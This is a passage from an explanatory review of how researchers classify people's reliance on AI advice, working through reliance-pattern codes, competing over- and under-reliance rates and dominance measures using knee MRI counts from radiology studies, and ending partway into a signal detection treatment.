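# Human-AI concordance frameworks: classifying reliance by whether person and system agree and are correct

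## What is recorded when a person decides with AI advice

When a person decides with advice from an AI system, each can be right or wrong, and the two can agree or disagree. A concordance framework is any scheme that sorts AI-assisted decisions by correctness and agreement. Researchers in human-computer interaction and medicine use these schemes to judge whether people follow AI advice too readily, too rarely, or about as often as they should.

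For example, a radiologist may have to decide whether a knee MRI shows a lesion. She studies the scan, and her first judgment is no. An AI system then gives its own diagnosis, the AI advice, which is yes. She looks again and changes her answer to yes, which is her final decision. Researchers also need a reference answer, the diagnosis they treat as true for that scan. If the reference answer is yes, her first judgment was wrong, and the AI advice and her final decision were right.

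*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed this order, with 12 certified radiologists and 120 knee scans. The simulated AI gave the correct diagnosis 80% of the time, and the radiologists' first judgments were correct 79% of the time.

Marking each answer 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't gives a three-digit code, which Campagner and colleagues call a reliance pattern. The digits stand, in order, for the first judgment, the AI advice and the final decision. The radiologist above produced 011. If she had kept her original answer, the code would have been 010. A 1 means the answer was correct, not that a lesion was present, so a radiologist who first sees a lesion in a healthy knee and changes her mind after the AI disagrees also produces 011.

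Eight codes are possible. For a yes-or-no question, they also show who agreed with whom, because only one answer is wrong and two matching digits must mean two matching answers. If a question has three or more possible answers, two matching digits may not mean agreement, because two wrong answers can differ.

Some studies record more than the code requires. The knee radiologists rated their confidence from 1 to 6 both before and after seeing the advice, and these ratings can show whether the advice affected someone who never changed her answer. In a companion study of heart tracings (electrocardiograms, or ECGs), 21 medical professionals in Siena answered once alone, again after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and a third time after reading an explanation for it. The third answer was the final decision, so the code reflects the advice and the explanation together.

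### Why agreement and accuracy fall short

The simplest thing to measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI advice. It requires neither a first judgment nor a reference answer, which is probably part of its appeal, but it does not show whether the person was right to agree. Final decisions matched the advice 79% of the time in the ECG study and 81% of the time in a much larger study of endoscopy videos that Campagner and colleagues also analysed. Yet 27% of the agreements in the ECG study were on a wrong answer, compared with 11% in the endoscopy study.

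Agreement also includes both people who changed their answer because of the advice and people who already held the same view. The knee study and a small study of spinal X-rays, with seven orthopaedists and 12 images, had similar rates of agreement, 71% in one and 72% in the other. But the orthopaedists switched to the AI's answer in 19% of all cases, while the knee radiologists did so in only 3%. Nearly all of the agreement in the knee study therefore existed before the AI gave any advice.

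Splitting the results by whether the AI was right helps, but does not solve this problem. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 pilot study of mammography, radiologists were correct 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Bad advice may explain some of this 50-point gap. But mammograms that are hard for the AI may well be hard for radiologists too, in which case they would have done worse on those images even without advice. Telling these explanations apart requires a record of the radiologist's judgment of each image before seeing the AI's suggestion.

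Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, has a different weakness. It does not show how the person used the advice. Based on the averages in the knee study, a radiologist who ignored the AI completely would have been correct 79% of the time, and one who always copied it would have been correct 80% of the time. Their accuracy would have been nearly the same even though they treated the advice in opposite ways.

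Accuracy can also stay flat when advice improves and worsens decisions in similar numbers. The knee radiologists changed their answers in about 6% of cases. Based on Campagner and colleagues' figures, roughly three in five of those changes were for the better and two in five for the worse, a net gain of about one scan in a hundred. Someone who saw only the accuracy before and after would conclude that the advice had almost no effect. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) argues more generally that researchers often conflate how people rely on advice with how good their decisions are, although different ways of relying affect decision quality differently.

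The AI's accuracy on its own shows even less about how people use its advice. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, points out that standard scores measure a model's outputs independently of what people do with them. Such a score doesn't change when a user abandons a correct judgment because of the model.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

Researchers can measure trust in a system with a questionnaire, but they have to measure reliance from what people decide. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice.

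People's reported trust in a system may not match their reliance on it. Lee notes that people under time pressure may follow a system they say they distrust, and that people who report high trust may still set its advice aside in a critical case. Trusting a system in general also differs from believing that it is right about the scan on the screen.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and intended reliance followed the AI's recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. The questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often participants agreed with the AI. This relationship should not be dismissed, but it is far too weak for the questionnaire to replace measuring the behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown that participants followed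 the right advice, because agreeing with the AI can also mean following wrong advice.

The literature does not clearly separate trust from reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review experiments on the subject and describe "demonstrated trust", which researchers infer from behaviour such as agreeing with the AI. In practice, this is close to reliance. A reported rise in trust may therefore refer to survey answers or to decisions, and it is worth checking which.

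### From misuse of automation to single decisions

The concern behind these measures predates current AI. In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineering researcher Victor Riley published an influential analysis of how people use automation. They defined "use" as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, and "misuse" as overreliance, which can lead operators to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes the opposite failing, "disuse", as under-use of automated aids.

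Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of too much and too little reliance. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for people to understand the automation fully. Much later research has therefore aimed at calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do.

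Calibrated trust is a sensible goal, but it is not enough for the radiologist to decide which advice to accept. She could know that the AI is right on 80% of scans and accept its advice on a random 80% of them. Her estimate of the AI's accuracy would be perfect, but whether she accepted its advice on a given scan would be unrelated to whether that advice was correct.

Work on AI advice has therefore moved towards individual decisions. The usual definition of appropriate reliance is following AI advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues, in work from 2023 that Raees and Papangelis discuss at length, set a more demanding standard, under which people should be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A lucky guess counts as appropriate under the usual definition but should not under theirs, although a table of outcomes does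 not directly show which decisions were lucky.

### Three ways to read the same record

Raees and Papangelis sort current practice into three views, which they call Traditional, Appropriateness and Dominance. Casolin, Salim and Newell had already made the same comparison in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). The views differ in which parts of the record they use and which cases they count.

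The Traditional view needs only the correctness of the AI advice and the final decision. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and everything else is appropriate. Researchers can apply it even when people see the advice from the start and never give a first judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses this view or a very similar one. It divides appropriate reliance into following correct advice and overriding wrong advice, and reports that participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

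The Traditional view is open to the same objection as agreement. It counts a radiologist who reaches a wrong diagnosis alone and then sees the AI give the same one (000) as over-relying, just like a colleague who abandons a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one (100). Casolin and colleagues argue that without a record of what the person decided before the advice, nobody can separate reliance from an outcome that would have occurred anyway. This seems right, at least if "reliance" means that the advice made a difference.

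Under Schemmer and colleagues' Appropriateness view, researchers also record the person's first judgment and count only the cases in which it disagreed with the advice and one of the two was correct. They then measure how often people switched to correct advice and how often they resisted wrong advice. They drop the other cases because reliance cannot be inferred when the first judgment and the advice coincide (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025). This excludes a lot of data. In the knee study, the radiologists and the AI initially agreed on roughly 70% of cases.

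The Dominance view keeps all eight codes. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* to measure a system's influence on human judgment. They call harmful influence automation bias and helpful influence algorithm appreciation. Each code's name combines the direction of reliance with its result, "beneficial" or "detrimental".

Two codes are enough to show how far the views diverge:

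| View | Uses the first judgment? | Cases counted | Name for 011 | Name for 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | No | All | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Appropriateness | Yes | Initial disagreements | Correct AI reliance | Not counted |
| Dominance | Yes | All | Beneficial over-reliance | Detrimental reliance |

The entry "beneficial over-reliance" is easy to misread. It describes the radiologist from the opening example, who corrected a mistake thanks to good advice, and most other authors would not call that over-reliance. In the Dominance view, "over-reliance" means that she gave up her own judgment for the AI's, and "beneficial" means that she was right to do so.

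Authors who use "over-reliance" for a mistake may not mean the same mistake. In the broad sense, it covers every final decision that matches wrong advice, which for a yes-or-no question includes both 000 and 100. In the narrow sense, it covers only 100, where the person gave up a correct first judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses the narrow sense. Lee instead calls the broad sense "accept-on-wrong" and the narrow one "changed-to-wrong", which is clearer. An over-reliance rate is hard to interpret, and impossible to compare with another, unless the reader knows which sense is meant.

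Raees and Papangelis call the field's constructs "still fragmented", and the tables have no agreed name either. "Reliance patterns" and "appropriateness of reliance" are both in use. "Human-AI concordance matrix" does not appear to be the established name of any published method, and "concordance framework" is a general description with no single author. The word "concordance" can also mislead in medicine, where it often means only agreement. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in cancer care, uses it for the match between an AI's recommendations and those of a hospital's team of specialists, and warns that such a match does not show that either was correct. The specialists sometimes overruled the AI for good reasons, such as a patient's other illnesses or preferences, that were missing from the AI's input.

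## The eight combinations of first judgment, AI advice and final decision

Only the Dominance view gives each of the eight reliance patterns a name of its own. The names that Cabitza and colleagues chose in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* look arbitrary at first, but they follow a rule. The noun describes what the person did with the advice:

- **Reliance:** the advice matched her first judgment, and she kept it.
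- **Under-reliance:** the advice matched her first judgment, and she changed her answer anyway.
- **Self-reliance:** the advice contradicted her first judgment, and she kept it.
- **Over-reliance:** the advice contradicted her first judgment, and she switched.

The adjective, "beneficial" or "detrimental", depends only on whether the final decision was correct.

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) also links each pattern to a cognitive bias or similar effect, listed in the last column of this table.

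| Pattern | First judgment | AI advice | Final decision | Name | Associated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | Automation complacency |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | Extreme algorithmic aversion |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | Conservatism bias |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | Algorithm appreciation |
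| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | Automation bias |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | Algorithmic aversion |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | Extreme algorithmic aversion |
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | Confirmation bias (on later cases) |

Suppose the radiologist examines a knee that contains a lesion, so the correct answer is yes. If she and the AI both miss it and she keeps her answer of no, the pattern is 000. Automation complacency would mean that she stopped checking because the AI seemed to be handling the case. If she looks again, finds the lesion and changes her answer to yes despite the AI's no, the pattern is 001. Extreme algorithmic aversion would mean that she trusts the AI so little that its agreement makes her doubt herself.

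Now suppose that she misses the lesion and the AI detects it. If she keeps her answer, the result is 010, which reflects conservatism bias, a reluctance to revise an opinion she already holds. If she switches, the result is 011, and she reaches the right diagnosis through algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's judgment over a human one.

In 100 and 101, she has found the lesion and the AI advises that there isn't one. If she accepts the advice (100), the table associates her decision with automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking, or despite evidence against it. If she keeps her first judgment (101), she is right, but the table still associates her decision with a bias, algorithmic aversion.

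In the last two rows, she and the AI both detect the lesion. The combination is 110 if she then changes her mind and 111 if she keeps her diagnosis. The reference to confirmation bias on later cases presumably means that the AI's agreement on this scan could make her less critical on the next one.

The biases are possible causes of the patterns, not findings. A radiologist may resist wrong advice because she dislikes algorithms or because she can see the lesion, and the pattern is 101 in both cases. Whether a pattern can reveal a bias is a separate question. The labels "beneficial" and "detrimental" also don't describe what the AI contributed to the decision.

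The digits record correctness, not the diagnosis, so each row also covers the matching case of a healthy knee. That makes 16 situations, and a reader cannot tell a missed lesion from a false alarm by the code alone.

### The knee MRI counts

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts of all eight patterns for seven clinical datasets. One of these, the knee MRI study, is a convenient worked example because every pattern occurs at least once.

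| Pattern | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 82 | 5.3% |
| 001 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 010 | 238 | 15.4% |
| 011 | 46 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 21 | 1.4% |
| 101 | 202 | 13.0% |
| 110 | 11 | 0.7% |
| 111 | 947 | 61.2% |
| Total | 1,548 | 100% |

Three accuracies follow directly from these counts:

- **The person alone:** the patterns that start with 1 give 21 + 202 + 11 + 947 = 1,181 correct first judgments, or 76.3%.
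- **The AI alone:** the patterns with 1 in the middle give 238 + 46 + 11 + 947 = 1,242 correct pieces of advice, or 80.2%.
- **The final decision:** the patterns that end in 1 give 1 + 46 + 202 + 947 = 1,196 correct final decisions, or 77.3%.

With advice, the radiologists therefore did one percentage point better than they had alone but about three points worse than the AI, so the team did not achieve complementarity.

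The first judgment and the AI advice differed in correctness in 507 cases. The AI was right in 284 of these and the radiologist in 223. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of the 507 cases. In 238 of those 440, they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice (pattern 010), which accounts for about two-thirds of the 352 wrong final decisions. Wrong advice displaced a correct judgment only 21 times, although automation bias is often the main worry about AI advice.

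### Checking the counts against the original study

The table contains 1,548 decisions, which does not match the study that Campagner and colleagues describe in the same paper. Twelve radiologists reading 120 scans each would have made 1,440 decisions.

The original report of the experiment, *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, does not resolve this discrepancy. Each radiologist actually read 240 scans, seeing the AI's diagnosis from the start for half of them and first recording their own diagnosis for the other half. Only the second half can produce three-digit codes, which again gives 12 × 120 = 1,440. Counting all 240 scans would give 2,880. The published total equals 12 × 129, so nine extra decisions per radiologist would account for it, but neither paper mentions any.

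Other datasets in the same table have similar problems:

- **Colorectal endoscopy:** the counts add up to 10,580, almost exactly the 10,584 decisions expected from 21 endoscopists and 504 video clips.
- **ECG:** the counts add up to 840, twice the 420 expected from 21 readers and 20 tracings. This would make sense if the table includes both revised answers, the one after the advice and the one after the explanation.
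- **Spinal X-rays:** the counts add up to 288, although seven orthopaedists reading 12 images would produce only 84.

A typing error in the knee column therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. The counts may include some decisions more than once, or include data that the descriptions leave out.

The accuracies also differ between publications. The 79% given earlier for the knee radiologists' first judgments comes from the February 2026 paper, *Under what influence*. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* gives 77% for the four less specialised radiologists and 81% for the eight subspecialists, or about 80% overall. The October counts give 76.3%.

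The October counts also differ from the 2023 report on accuracy after the advice, and this difference affects the conclusion. In the 2023 report, radiologists who recorded their own diagnosis before seeing plain advice reached 84% or 85%, depending on their specialisation. They reached only 73% or 80% when the advice came with a heat map of the image regions that most influenced it. The average over both conditions is about 81%, slightly above the AI's 80%, whereas the October counts give 77.3%, clearly below the AI. According to the 2023 report, AI advice without heat maps made radiologists significantly more accurate than the AI alone. The October counts include decisions made with heat maps, which explains part of the reversal but not all of it.

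None of this affects the arithmetic, and the counts still show well how the measures work. They are weaker evidence about how radiologists behave. It would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from a difference of three or four points until someone reconciles the versions.

### Measuring dominance for better and for worse

Cabitza and colleagues call an AI system's influence on human judgment "technological dominance" and measure helpful and harmful influence separately. In the knee data, 47 changes of mind corrected an error and 32 introduced one.

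Casolin and colleagues set out the two measures from *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. Both are odds ratios, which divide the odds of one event by the odds of another. With N as the total number of cases and n(100) as the number that show pattern 100, they are:

Automation bias = [n(100) / (N − n(100))] ÷ [n(101) / (N − n(101))]

Detrimental algorithmic aversion = [n(010) / (N − n(010))] ÷ [n(011) / (N − n(011))]

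Automation bias is the odds of giving in to wrong advice (100) divided by the odds of resisting it (101). In the knee data, these odds are 21 to 1,527 and 202 to 1,346, which gives a ratio of 0.09. Detrimental algorithmic aversion is the odds of rejecting correct advice (010) divided by the odds of accepting it (011). These odds are 238 to 1,310 and 46 to 1,502, which gives a ratio of 5.93.

Casolin and colleagues interpret an automation bias above 1 as negative dominance and an aversion below 1 as positive dominance. The knee radiologists show neither, because they rarely let the AI mislead or correct them.

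The cut-off at 1 is lenient. Automation bias equals 1 when people give in to wrong advice as often as they resist it. A radiologist who abandoned four in ten of the correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted would still score below 1, which *Under what influence* treats as no significant indication of automation bias. The paper also states that the measure equals 1 when people never resist wrong advice, but its formula gives an infinite value in that case.

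Using N in the formulas has another problem. Only 223 of the 1,548 knee decisions show whether a radiologist with a correct answer would resist wrong advice. *Under what influence* presents using all the cases as an advantage over the rates RAIR and RSR, which use only the relevant disagreements, because a larger sample can reduce uncertainty. But the other 1,325 decisions contain no information about resisting wrong advice, so it is hard to see what they add.

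Cases in which the first judgment and the advice were both right or both wrong do change the scores, however. If we delete all 1,041 of them, automation bias falls from 0.09 to 0.07 and aversion rises from 5.93 to 8.87, even though the radiologists' responses to disagreement stay the same. Two groups that respond to disagreement in the same way can therefore get different scores just because one group's first judgments match the AI's advice more often.

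Cabitza and colleagues applied their measures to four of their earlier medical studies. Casolin and colleagues report that this analysis found more negative dominance when the AI's advice came with an explanation, while the evidence on positive dominance was mixed. The two kinds of dominance can evidently change independently, so they are worth measuring separately even if the formulas have faults.

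*Under what influence* adds several measures that are easier to interpret:

- **Dominance strength** is the share of cases in which the person changed her answer. The knee counts give 79 out of 1,548, or 0.05.
- **Dominance orientation** is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by all changes. It runs from −1 to +1, and the knee counts give (47 − 32) / 79, or 0.19.
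- **Deference strength** counts only changes that brought the person into agreement with the AI. If the question has two possible answers, these are patterns 011 and 100, which make up 67 cases, or 0.04.
- **AI decision impact** divides the odds of a correct final decision by the odds of a correct first judgment. The knee counts give 1.06, where 1 would mean no effect.

Some of the values the paper reports for the knee study differ from those calculated from the October counts. The paper also calls "self-anchoring bias" what the 2023 paper called "detrimental algorithmic aversion".

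| Measure | Published in February 2026 | Calculated from the October 2026 counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AI decision impact | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Dominance strength | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Dominance orientation | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Deference strength | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Automation bias | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 6.94 | 5.93 |

Agreement and overall impact match, so the two papers probably describe much the same data. They differ on the measures that depend on who changed their mind and in which direction. The February values for dominance and deference imply that roughly half of all changes moved away from the AI's answer, but in the October counts only 12 of the 79 changes did. In both versions, the radiologists rejected correct advice far more often than they gave in to wrong advice, though the exact size of either bias is much less certain.

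### Where the names clash

Schemmer and colleagues call 011 "correct AI reliance" instead of "beneficial over-reliance". They call 100 "incorrect AI reliance", 101 "correct self-reliance" and 010 "incorrect self-reliance". Self-reliance means the same thing in both schemes, but only the scheme with "beneficial over-reliance" defines switching to the AI's answer as excessive.

*Under what influence* lists a third vocabulary alongside its own. In this vocabulary, 011 is "correct adherence", 100 is "detrimental adherence", 101 is "corrective overriding" and 010 is "detrimental overriding". These names are probably the clearest, because "adherence" and "overriding" describe what the person did without implying that they should have done otherwise.

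The differences have large practical effects. This table applies three meanings of "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" to the same 1,548 knee decisions, treating the question as yes or no.

| Meaning | Over-reliance | Decisions | Under-reliance | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (Traditional view) | 000 and 100 | 103 | 010 and 110 | 249 |
| Narrow | 100 | 21 | 010 | 238 |
| Dominance view | 011 and 100 | 67 | 001 and 110 | 12 |

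A researcher could report either 249 or 12 cases of under-reliance from the same data. A reader who saw only the smaller number could conclude that the radiologists hardly ever gave the AI too little weight, even though they rejected correct advice 238 times. The Dominance view still counts those rejections, but as "detrimental self-reliance", so someone searching for under-reliance could miss them.

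Most other schemes have no name for patterns 001 and 110, in which the person abandons an answer that matched the advice. Schemmer and colleagues leave both out, and the Traditional view counts 001 as appropriate reliance and 110 as under-reliance. *Under what influence* lists no alternative name for either.

Leaving out 001 and 110 would be reasonable if they never occurred. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi define a condition called Agreement, under which the final decision must match the first judgment and the advice whenever those two agree, so both patterns must have zero probability. The knee data nearly meet this condition, with only 12 exceptions. But the patterns are too common to ignore in the colorectal endoscopy and spinal X-ray data, where they make up about 4% and 9% of decisions, respectively.

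The reasons for these patterns are less clear. Extreme algorithmic aversion is one explanation, but a second look at the evidence could have the same result. In three of the endoscopy datasets, participants watched each video again with the AI's markings on it before making a final decision. Some may have noticed something new or made a different mistake.

Pattern 001 can also result from coding answers only as right or wrong. In one of these datasets, participants scored the severity of ulcerative colitis instead of answering yes or no. A participant could choose a wrong score, see a different wrong score from the AI, and then move to the right one without rejecting a shared answer. Pattern 001 occurs in 52 of the 4,336 decisions in that dataset, but in only seven of the 9,629 decisions in the two datasets from the same study that asked whether a lesion was present. This difference is consistent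 with many of the 52 not being cases of aversion.

Even in the knee study, where radiologists rarely abandoned an answer that matched the AI's advice, leaving out those cases would change the result. When radiologists switched to the AI's answer, they corrected 46 errors and introduced 21, a net gain of 25 correct decisions. When they abandoned an answer that matched the advice, they corrected one error and introduced 11, a net loss of 10. An analysis limited to initial disagreements would therefore show a gain of 25 correct decisions instead of the actual 15.

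## Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance calculated from the table

Most experiments reduce the eight patterns to a few percentages, but researchers often use the same name for rates with different denominators. In *How Do We Measure Over-Reliance?*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and Malizia (2026) rewrite existing measures of over-reliance as probabilities and calculate all of them on one synthetic dataset, which makes them easier to compare. The knee MRI counts allow a similar comparison on real decisions.

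### The broad rates

The broad rates ignore the first judgment. Adding together the patterns that share their last two digits reduces the eight knee counts to four:

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice right | 993 (011 and 111) | 249 (010 and 110) | 1,242 |
| AI advice wrong | 203 (001 and 101) | 103 (000 and 100) | 306 |

Broad over-reliance is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the decision was also wrong (103/306, or 34%). Broad under-reliance is the share of cases with correct advice in which the decision was wrong (249/1,242, or 20%). Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, and Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) use the terms in this broad sense.

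Someone who ignores the AI will usually score above zero on both rates. The radiologists' first judgments were wrong in 83 of the 306 cases where the AI was wrong, and in 284 of the 1,242 where it was right. If they had kept every first judgment, their broad over-reliance would have been 27% and their broad under-reliance 23%. Seeing the advice raised the first rate to 34% and lowered the second to 20%. Most of the "over-reliance" in the table therefore consists of errors that the radiologists had already made on their own.

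### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, designed their measures to avoid this problem. They calculate one rate for each direction of initial disagreement:

RAIR = n(011) / [n(011) + n(010)]

RSR = n(101) / [n(101) + n(100)]

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

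For the knee radiologists, RAIR is 46/284, or 0.16, and RSR is 202/223, or 0.91. They accepted about one in six of the AI's corrections and resisted about nine in ten of its mistakes. Narrow under-reliance is 1 − RAIR, or 84%, and narrow over-reliance is 1 − RSR, or 9%.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the other four patterns partly because reliance is hard to infer when the person's first judgment matches the AI's advice. They also doubt that the result reflects reliance when a person abandons an answer the AI shared. They use the term human-AI collaboration for cases where both are wrong at first and the person then gives the right answer, which matters for the team's accuracy but lies outside their measure.

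They call the pair of rates the "appropriateness of reliance" and plot it as a point in a square, with RAIR on one axis and RSR on the other. The ideal is the corner where both equal 1. They expect nobody to reach it in practice, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could recognise.

The same paper gives "appropriate reliance" a different meaning. It is a yes-or-no criterion, met when the final decisions are more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone, whatever the RAIR and RSR. The knee radiologists don't meet it, regardless of how well they handled individual disagreements.

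### Why the same decisions look so different

Over-reliance seems to have been the radiologists' main problem when measured by the broad rates, but under-reliance was much more common by the narrow rates. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review gives a third version of the rates, which divides the number of each kind of error by the total number of initial disagreements.

| Denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
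|---|---|---|
| All cases with wrong advice, or all with correct advice (broad) | 103/306 = 34% | 249/1,242 = 20% |
| Only those in which the first judgment differed in correctness from the advice (narrow) | 21/223 = 9% | 238/284 = 84% |
| All initial disagreements | 21/507 = 4% | 238/507 = 47% |

Over-reliance falls from 34% to 9% under the narrow rate because that rate excludes 82 of the 103 wrong decisions. In those 82, the radiologist and the AI shared the error from the start.

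Under-reliance rises for a different reason. In 958 of the 1,242 cases with correct advice, the radiologist already had the right answer, and she kept it in 947 of them. These easy cases make up most of the broad denominator, so including them obscures her performance in the other 284, where she needed to change her answer and usually didn't.

Both calculations are legitimate, but they serve different purposes. A hospital that wants to know how many AI errors will get past its radiologists needs the broad rate, because a missed lesion is just as bad for the patient if the radiologist would have missed it without the AI. Someone who wants to know whether the AI misleads radiologists needs the narrow rate. A manager who saw only the broad rates might train the radiologists to be more sceptical of the AI, even though their most common error by far was rejecting advice that would have corrected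 them.

The third version's two rates can be added. Their sum, 51%, is the share of initial disagreements that ended in a wrong decision. But each rate depends on how often the AI was right in those disagreements. The over-reliance rate of 4% is low partly because the AI was wrong in fewer than half of them. Raees and Papangelis also word the under-reliance formula loosely. Its numerator is every wrong final decision despite correct advice. That would include the 11 cases of pattern 110, which did not begin with a disagreement, and would raise the rate to 49%.

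### Agreement, switching and accuracy after disagreement

Many experiments report simpler measures, sometimes alongside RAIR and RSR. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used all of the following in an experiment in which 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI:

- **Agreement fraction** is the share of all final decisions that match the AI advice, 1,096/1,548 or 71% for the knee data. Only 67 of those matches came from a change of answer.
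- **Switch fraction** is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. For the knee data it is 67/507, or 13%. This removes agreement that already existed, but it combines 46 switches that corrected an error with 21 that introduced one.
- **Accuracy after initial disagreement** is the share of initial disagreements that ended in a correct decision. For the knee data it is 248/507, or 49%, roughly what the radiologists would have achieved by tossing a coin whenever the AI disagreed with them.

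He et al. call the last measure "Accuracy-wid". The formula in their paper divides all correct final decisions by the number of initial disagreements. Applied literally to the knee data, it would give 236%. The numerator should include only correct final decisions that followed an initial disagreement, as it does in Raees and Papangelis's version.

Accuracy after disagreement does not show which mistakes people made. A group with the same 507 disagreements could accept 80% of correct advice and reject only 9% of wrong advice. It would score 49%, the same as the knee radiologists, even though it deferred to the AI almost as often as they ignored it.

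When a question has more than two possible answers, a participant and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. This could happen in He and colleagues' study, where participants chose from four options. In those cases, choosing between the two answers could not produce a correct decision, so even a group with perfect judgment about when to switch could score below 100%.

### What blind switching would produce

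A radiologist who ignored all advice would have an RSR of 1, so an RSR of 0.91 does not by itself show that a radiologist can tell good advice from bad. Any single rate needs to be compared with what someone without that ability would score.

Suppose that a radiologist never considers whether the AI might be right. Whenever it disagrees with her, she lets a random number decide, and switches with probability q. Among the cases in which she was wrong and the AI right, she switches in a share q, so her expected RAIR is q. Among the cases in which she was right and the AI wrong, she also switches in a share q and keeps her answer in the rest, so her expected RSR is 1 − q. Therefore:

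RAIR + RSR = q + (1 − q) = 1

For blind switchers, RAIR and RSR sum to 1 whatever the value of q. They fall on the diagonal of Schemmer and colleagues' square, between never switching (RAIR 0, RSR 1) and always switching (RAIR 1, RSR 0). A sum above 1 means that people switched more readily when the AI was right than when it was wrong, and a sum below 1 means the reverse.

The knee radiologists' sum is 1.07. If they had made their 67 switches at random, they would have corrected about 37 or 38 errors and introduced 29 or 30. They corrected 46 and introduced 21, which is somewhat better than chance, but not nearly as good as one might assume from an RSR of 0.91.

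This baseline also changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own results. Without explanations, their participants had an RSR of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues interpret as a high ability to recognise wrong advice. But the participants' RAIR was 30%. People who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would have had an RSR of 70%, so the participants showed almost no sign of telling wrong advice from correct advice.

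Neither rate is very informative without the other. Anything that makes people less willing to switch will reduce narrow over-reliance, even if their judgment hasn't improved. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose complementary measures to detect such unwanted effects. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and eight under-reliance, so at least five reported only over-reliance.

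When one rate rises and the other falls, it may also mean that people are switching more. Casolin and colleagues found that explanations with examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on the features of a case. RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. More switching without better judgment could explain both results, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change in judgment as well, since the increase in RAIR could be anywhere from 0.3% to 32.9%.

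The broad measures have a similar weakness, because they can rise when people are no better at recognising errors. Suppose that the AI is right in 70% of cases, and that an explanation makes people follow its advice 10 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. "Appropriate reliance" in the Traditional view gains 7 points from the correct advice and loses 3 from the incorrect advice, a net rise of 4 points. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised this measure by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against interpreting these increases as a better ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because the effect on following advice did not differ measurably between the two.

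### The same rates in signal detection theory

Psychologists who study perception have long dealt with a similar problem. A radar operator who reports an aircraft at every flicker will miss none, even if she can't tell aircraft from noise. Signal detection theory separates her ability to distinguish the two from her willingness to say "aircraft". It does this by comparing her hit rate, the share of real aircraft she reports, with her false-alarm rate, the share of noise she reports as aircraft.

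For AI advice, the "signal" is an initial disagreement in which the AI is right, and switching corresponds to saying "aircraft". RAIR is the hit rate, and 1 − RSR is the false-alarm rate. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives RAIR + RSR − 1, which is 0 for a blind switcher and 0.07 for the knee radiologists. This is Youden's index, which for a diagnostic test is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

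The theory's usual measure of ability, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), first converts each rate to a position on a normal curve:

d′ = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR)

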